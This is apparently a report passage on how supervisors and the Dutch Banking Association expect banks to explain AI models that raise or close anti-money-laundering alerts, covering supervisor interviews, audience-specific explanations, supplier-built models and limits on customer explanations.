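No supervisor in these sources prescribes a format for explaining a single alert. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) reports on 13 interviews with 21 employees of three Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. The authority responsible for anti-money-laundering supervision allowed any type of AI that a bank could properly explain, internally and to the authority. It had no definition of a sufficient explanation and judged each case separately.

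The interviewers asked which of ten kinds of information supervisors need, from the reasons for a particular outcome to the names of the people accountable for the system. For money laundering, the supervisors wanted all ten. One bank expected them to want only four, which did not include the reasons for a particular outcome. The other bank agreed with the supervisors on nearly everything. Two banks are too few to show how common such misunderstandings are.

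The Dutch Banking Association recommends different explanations for different readers:

| Reader | Purpose | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Understand why an alert arose | Detailed explanation of the alert, work instructions |
| Owners of the risk or model | Show when the model does and does not raise alerts | Explanations of single cases and of the whole model |
| Compliance staff | Check that the model follows policy | Explanation of the whole model, analysis of coverage and residual risk |
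| Developers, validators and supervisors | Understand the technical workings | Technical documentation, explanations of single cases and of the whole model |

The association also notes that people justify decisions with narratives, whereas a model's output is explained by features and their importance. It would therefore focus more on proving that the model works well overall. That is reasonable for alerts that reach an analyst, who will write a narrative anyway, but less so for automatic closures, where the model's features are the only reasons on file.

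Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that few national authorities had issued guidance on model risk, and that most of it dealt with explanation only indirectly, for example by requiring directors to understand the models. They think supervisors will often conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent", depending on its use and on who is asking. They suggest that authorities could accept complex models that are hard to explain if these perform better and the bank adds adequate safeguards. These are their own views, not BIS policy.

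Models bought from outside suppliers, which include most large language models, create a further problem. In a British survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the firms only partly understood the AI they used, because suppliers had built it. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates does not consider a supplier's model fit for purpose unless the bank using it fully understands it, but Japan's regulator lets validators work with the best information available. The same language model could therefore be acceptable in one country but not in another.

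Customers are entitled to much less. The Dutch Banking Association cites a case involving the Dutch online bank bunq, in which a court confirmed that anti-money-laundering duties can outweigh a person's request for a detailed explanation of a model. The most sensitive part of a justification is the sentence about what would have changed the result. In an example from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a mortgage applicant is told that 15% less debt would have led to approval. That helps the applicant, but a launderer could use the equivalent sentence about the furniture shop to avoid the next alert, so the bank should restrict access to it and log who reads it.
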